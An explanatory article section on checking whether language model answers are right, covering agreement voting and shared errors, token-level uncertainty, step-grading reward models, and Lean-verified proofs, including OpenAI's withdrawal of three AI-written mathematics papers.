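Ding (2026) tested agreement on harder questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had collected for a course, with 50 samples per question. Agreement predicted right answers in every comparison, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. Those answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for all its answers, so strong agreement was almost useless as a sign of correctness. Agreement was a better predictor for a smaller model that wrote out its reasoning. That model's answers were right 58% of the time overall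 and 72% when at least 80% of the samples agreed.

Using a second company's model doesn't fully solve the problem. In an exploratory check, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain.

Reasoning training might make shared errors more common. Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off, so Althoubi compared the two modes in the same model, measuring the chance that two wrong answers to a question match. In the salt-marsh example, the wrong answers were 16, 16 and 3. One of the three possible pairs matches, so the chance is one in three. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On competition mathematics, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. But the model also made fewer errors with reasoning on. The share of questions where fewer than half the samples were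 right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so a shared error could mislead the vote on fewer questions.

A method based on disagreement cannot catch an error that every sample shares. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who drew 15 samples per question. A common measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting errors when the samples varied and 0.46 when all of them gave the same wrong answer.

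Taking the majority answer can even make a model less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%, a majority of nine samples is right only 27% of the time, because voting favours the model's most common answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most hard science problems. The level of agreement among a few samples, the natural warning sign, did not identify which problems voting would hurt.

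### Uncertainty as the model writes

Even a single attempt contains information about how sure the model was, because its probabilities for each next token show whether it had one clear continuation or many. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* followed this uncertainty through whole traces from five small models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. At each token, the researchers calculated the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when one continuation dominates. They also calculated

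p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the chosen token. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. A third measure estimates how sensitive the probability is to small changes in the model's parameters. The researchers applied all three to the next token and, separately, to the model's eventual answer.

This produced six curves for each trace. Five numbers summarized each curve: its average level in the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely a straight line fitted it. A simple classifier used the resulting 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right. On school mathematics, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across the models. The best result with complete traces was 0.807, barely better than the 0.80 from the first 300 tokens, so a developer could stop a doubtful attempt early. Uncertainty was generally higher in traces that ended in wrong answers.

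In one example, a model had to say how much more likely one dice result was than another. It correctly calculated the probabilities as 50% and 25%, then considered giving either their difference or their ratio. It chose the ratio and answered 200%, but the expected answer was the difference, 25%. One uncertainty measure rose to about 2.4 times its local average as the model committed to the ratio. But the uncertainty curves also peaked elsewhere, including at some headings, so a peak alone doesn't identify an error.

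Nobody has to read the trace to use this signal, but the signal has limits. On a set of logic puzzles, the classifier was close to chance for two of the five models. Each model answered each question only once, so the classifier may have partly learned which questions were hard. For Qwen3, one of the newer models, an existing measure that reduces the whole trace to a single number did as well as the classifier on the mathematics.

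### Grading each step

Another approach is to train a model to look for mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, distinguishes outcome reward models, which score only the final answer, from process reward models, which score the steps. Developers can use either kind to choose the best of several attempts. Judging steps can add information. In Fan and colleagues' study, step scores helped the models choose better attempts by an agent.

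Long traces make step grading difficult. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. In a flawless trace of 20 steps, it will flag at least one step a third of the time:

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

If a checker has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 87% of correct 100-step solutions. The developer could ignore isolated flags, but one of them may mark a real mistake, and a single mistake can be enough to make the answer wrong. If the model later notices and repairs a mistake, even a correct flag on that step is little help in predicting whether the final answer is right.

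Generating more attempts helps only if the grader tends to score right answers higher. Suppose one type of wrong answer appears in 10% of attempts, and the grader always gives it the top score. The developer ends up with that answer 10% of the time with one attempt, but 88% of the time with 20, because the grader selects it whenever at least one attempt contains it.

Graders based on language models can be quite inaccurate. Campos and colleagues' models judged whole programs they had written with an accuracy of 57% to 74%, averaged over working and broken programs, where guessing gets 50%. The models had to answer in one word, and gpt-oss would probably have done better if allowed to reason first. But that would have taken about 1,100 more tokens per program, removing much of the savings over running the tests. Step graders can also overlook missing steps, as the judges described earlier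 often did.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can test the steps themselves. Mathematicians can rewrite a proof as code for a proof assistant called Lean (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results under fixed rules. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in his talk *Lean* (2026) that only a small core program has to be trustworthy, and that other programs can check the same proof independently. This matters because Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantees.

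A valid proof guarantees its conclusion however the model came up with it, but most questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, have no formal statement to prove.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the papers the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did.

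Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on the wrong sign, so the withdrawals illustrate the kind of error it can prevent. But they are poor evidence that papers with Lean code were more reliable in this release. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so by chance alone the error was slightly more likely than not to fall among those papers. The case for formal proof therefore depends on how the checking works rather than on which papers were withdrawn.

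A reader still has to check what the code proves. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and get a statement that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as properly written, though it would reject any attempted proof.

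A correct proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the conjecture.

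Checking can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code used up the memory on the author's own computer. The code did compile on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

For some theorems, just reading the statement is a large task. The company Axiom Math has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not yet in the standard, expert-checked library. In November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The author considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right.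 A mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false, as allowing zero did with Fermat's Last Theorem, and then Axiom's system could not have proved it.
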